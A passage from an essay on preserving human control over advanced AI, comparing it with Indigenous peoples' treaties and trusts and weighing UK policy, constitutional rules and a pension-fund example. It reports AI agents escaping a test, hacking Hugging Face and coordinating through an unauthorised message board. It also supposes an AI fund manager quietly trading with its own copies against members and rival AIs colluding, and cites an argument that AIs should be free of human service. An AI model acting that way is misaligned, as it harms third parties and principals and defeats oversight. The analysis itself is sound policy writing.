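Britain relies more on cooperation. The AI Security Institute tests models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities, but it has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The chair of a parliamentary committee then asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of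 Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors. Burnham wants G20 countries to adopt these as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027.

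Independent checks are the most promising of the four, because they would address the problem that defeated many beneficiaries of federal trusts. But a compact would give nobody a right to sue unless countries wrote it into their own laws. Tribes in California had a similar problem when the Senate refused to ratify their treaties.

### Entrenched rules and rival AIs

An ordinary law like the Illinois act is easy to undo. Skadden notes that the state passed it despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, and Congress could override it by statute. Constitutional rules last longer if the stronger side cannot assemble the majority needed to change them. Humans could easily meet that condition today, because AIs have no votes. They might also want a constitutional rule that keeps it that way, since the owner of an AI with a vote could make a million copies of it before an election.

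Limits on AI would be costly, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more wealth a limit sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it. A country that kept strict limits could also fall behind countries that did not, so the strongest countries might be the ones whose people had the least control.

Barnett also objects on moral grounds, arguing that an AI with a sufficiently rich mind deserves freedom whether or not it is biological, and that permanently requiring it to serve humans would be treating it like a slave. A constitution that ruled out all rights for AIs could be unfair to them, as Fiji's entrenched land laws could be to tenants of Indian descent. A narrower rule could protect a minimum holding for humans and leave the status of AIs open.

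Rival AI companies might also act as outside protectors. While developers compete for customers, electricity and permits, humans have some of the leverage that the Haudenosaunee had when Britain and France were rivals. But rival AIs could make a deal without consulting humans, as Britain and the United States did with Britain's Native allies in 1783. The OpenAI agents in the July incident communicated through a message board that nobody had authorised, which shows that AIs can work together in ways their developers did not intend. Those agents came from one company, so the incident is not evidence that rivals would cooperate.

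### The loss of votes and labour

Humans have more leverage now than they may have later. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve the public partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. As AI replaces people in these roles, governments will have less reason to listen to the public. This can happen without anyone planning it, because each company or government department may find that an AI does a job better than a person, and those that refuse to switch may lose to competitors that do.

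Elections could continue, with politicians relying on AIs to draft laws and even to explain the law to them. In a milder version of this future, people live comfortably but have little say. Kulveit and colleagues compare human culture in that world to the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America today, whose art is flourishing while they remain marginal within larger states. In the worst version, people cannot afford food or energy.

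Their main historical evidence is the oil state, whose rulers can live on oil revenue and so depend less on taxpayers. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a change in what the state depends on. Norway is only a partial test, however, because it still needs its people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

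*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while AIs still needed human help, workers would keep some bargaining power. There is little sign of a stall so far. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September 2026 at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking AI's share of the economy and taxing its revenue to support people, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

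### One pension fund, two designs

Suppose a pension fund has $20 billion and gives the daily management to AIs. It could give them wide powers or restrict them closely.

| | Discretionary fund | Restricted fund |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may buy | Anything it thinks will benefit members | Listed shares and bonds, from companies with no link to the manager |
| Who holds the assets | Firms that the manager chooses | An independent bank |
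| Who checks the manager | A human board, using the manager's reports | An AI from another developer, which the members choose |
| Who must prove a case in court | The members | The manager |

In the discretionary fund, a disloyal manager could trade with companies run by copies of itself at prices slightly bad for the members, and no single trade would look improper. If this reduced the yearly return from 8% to 7%, the fund would have about $152 billion after thirty years instead of $201 billion, leaving aside contributions and pensions paid.

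The board could compare the fund's returns with those of similar funds, but if they normally differ by about three percentage points from year to year, it would need about 36 years of results to tell a loss of one point a year from bad luck with reasonable confidence. The members could not prove a breach in time, much like the owners of the Quinault forest, who could not monitor the trees.

The restricted fund would probably catch this manager, because the second AI could see every trade and the manager would have to justify it. The fund could still fail even if everyone followed its rules, because those rules could limit its returns. Suppose it earns 5% a year while AIs with more freedom earn 15%. After twenty years, its assets would have grown about 2.7 times and unrestricted assets more than sixteen times. If AI demand had meanwhile raised housing and energy prices tenfold, the fund could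 buy only about a quarter as much of either as it could at the start.

The fund would be safer if it could also own farmland and power stations, since their value would rise with those prices. But members might grow impatient if they saw other funds earn three times as much. They could ask the legislature to lift the restrictions, with support from AI companies that wanted to manage the money. A lawful vote would then turn the restricted fund into a discretionary one. Thousands of AI traders could also move prices against the fund without any of them having the intent that market manipulation law requires.

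### Which humans

All these comparisons treat humanity as one weaker population, but many peoples are already weaker than other human groups. For the Lakota or the Sámi, a promise that humans will control AI may mean control by the governments and companies that took their land or use it now. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a government staffed by AI henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny. Minorities would probably suffer first, even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

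Settling property rights before AI becomes more powerful would also lock in an unfair distribution. The poorest half of the world's people own about 2% of its wealth, and their main leverage comes from their work and, in some countries, their votes. Protecting existing titles would do little for them and could make it harder for peoples like the Cowichan to recover land that governments granted to others. Guaranteeing every person a minimum holding would help the poorest half far more, but richer people would have to agree to share what they own.

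AI could also strengthen some of these peoples. Cheap AI legal work might shorten delays like the one the Passamaquoddy and Penobscot faced before they had lawyers. AI that could search a century of damaged records might have helped Elouise Cobell trace some of the missing payments. The government would have the same tools, and probably better ones.
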